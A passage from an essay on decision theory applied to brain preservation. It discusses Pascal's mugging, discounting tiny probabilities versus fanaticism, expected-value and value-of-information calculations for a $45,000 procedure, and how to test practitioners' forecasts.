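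Bostrom's 2009 dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* shows where such reasoning can lead. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over by magic. Pascal thinks this wildly unlikely, so the mugger raises the offer. If the wallet holds $100 and Pascal gives the promise a one-in-a-trillion chance, any reward above $100 trillion has an expected value greater than the wallet's contents, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Treating larger promises as less believable avoids this result only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward grows, and the mugger can easily name a much larger reward.

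The philosopher Bradley Monton proposed in 2019 that we treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon put the threshold at 1 in 10,000. That was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day, a risk such men ignore. Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

This stops the mugger but creates other problems. In a fair lottery with enough tickets, each ticket's chance of winning is below the threshold, so ignoring all of those chances would mean ignoring the fact that somebody wins. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death and takes it a million times has about a 63 percent chance of dying.

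One repair for the lottery problem, which Petra Kosonen has examined, is to rank all the outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extreme ends. But Kosonen also argues that people who discount small probabilities can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off. To see the kind of inconsistency involved, suppose you ignore anything below 1 in 10,000, and you own a ticket that has a 1 in 6,000 chance of saving your life if a coin lands heads. Before the toss your chance is 1 in 12,000, so you would sell the ticket for a penny. If the coin lands heads, the chance becomes 1 in 6,000 and you would pay a lot to buy the ticket back, as you could have foreseen before you sold it.

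Hayden Wilkinson defends the opposite view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), that a tiny chance of a sufficiently vast good can be better than a modest good you are sure to get. Suppose you can exchange a guaranteed benefit for a 99 percent chance of something a million times as good, which seems an excellent trade. Each later trade similarly offers a much larger benefit and cuts the probability by another 1 percent of its current value. After about 2,750 trades, you have a one-in-a-trillion chance of an unimaginably large benefit. If every trade was an improvement, that chance is better than the guaranteed benefit you started with.

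Anyone who rejects that conclusion must either refuse a trade that barely changes the probability and multiplies the benefit by a million, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas call this a paradox because every option is hard to accept. Wilkinson accepts the tiny chance of a vast good, which makes it hard to refuse the mugger on principle.

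Buffon, Monton and Wilkinson would all count a 1 percent chance, which is 100 times Buffon's threshold and 20 trillion times Monton's. At 1 percent, the benefit must be worth $4.5 million to justify a $45,000 procedure, and a person might reasonably value many more years of life that highly. At one in a trillion, the benefit must be worth $45 quadrillion, which only an argument about astronomical value could support. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, while Wilkinson would base the decision on it. Monton would have to count it too, because it is 2,000 times his 2019 threshold.

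You can check which kind of argument you are relying on by dividing your p by a million. If you would still pay for preservation, your decision depends on the size of V, and your estimate of p hardly matters.

### Cheaper ways to act

A healthy person who isn't ready to pay for preservation can complete the paperwork with Sparks Brain Preservation now and reconsider later, because it charges no sign-up or annual fee. Funding research can also be a better use of money than paying for a preservation, because everyone facing the decision can learn from a single experiment.

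Suppose that you value success at $1.5 million and put p at 2 percent. Preservation has an expected value of $30,000, so you decline to pay $45,000. Now imagine an experiment that tries to read a learned memory from a preserved animal's brain. You think it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding if people preserved today can eventually be revived, and a 10 percent chance if they can't. In 1,000 possible worlds:

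- Revival is possible in 20, and the experiment succeeds in 12 of them.
- Revival is impossible in 980, and the experiment succeeds in 98 of them.

A success would raise p to 12/110, or about 11 percent, and make preservation worth about $164,000 to you. A failure would lower p to 0.9 percent. The experiment has an 11 percent chance of succeeding, and if it does, you gain about $119,000 by changing your mind. The experiment is therefore worth about $13,000 to you before you know the result, and $1.3 million to a hundred people in your position. Anyone who dies before the result gets nothing from it, which is the main reason for an older person to decide sooner.

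Writing down these probabilities before the experiment makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* similarly states in advance that the foundation would support services for the public if research showed that preserved brains contain useful information such as memories, and at least a minority of neuroscientists accepted the finding. The foundation judged that this had not happened yet. A stricter condition would include a date and say how many neuroscientists must accept the finding.

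The practitioners' forecasts can also serve as tests of their judgement. All the practitioners gave at least even odds that, by 2040, researchers would use the aldehyde method to preserve the wiring throughout several donated human brains. If that doesn't happen by 2040, it would be only weak evidence against their judgement, since events with even odds often fail to happen. But 15 of 19 were 90 percent confident that it would happen by 2050. If it hasn't happened by then, anyone who relied on their other estimates should lower p considerably.
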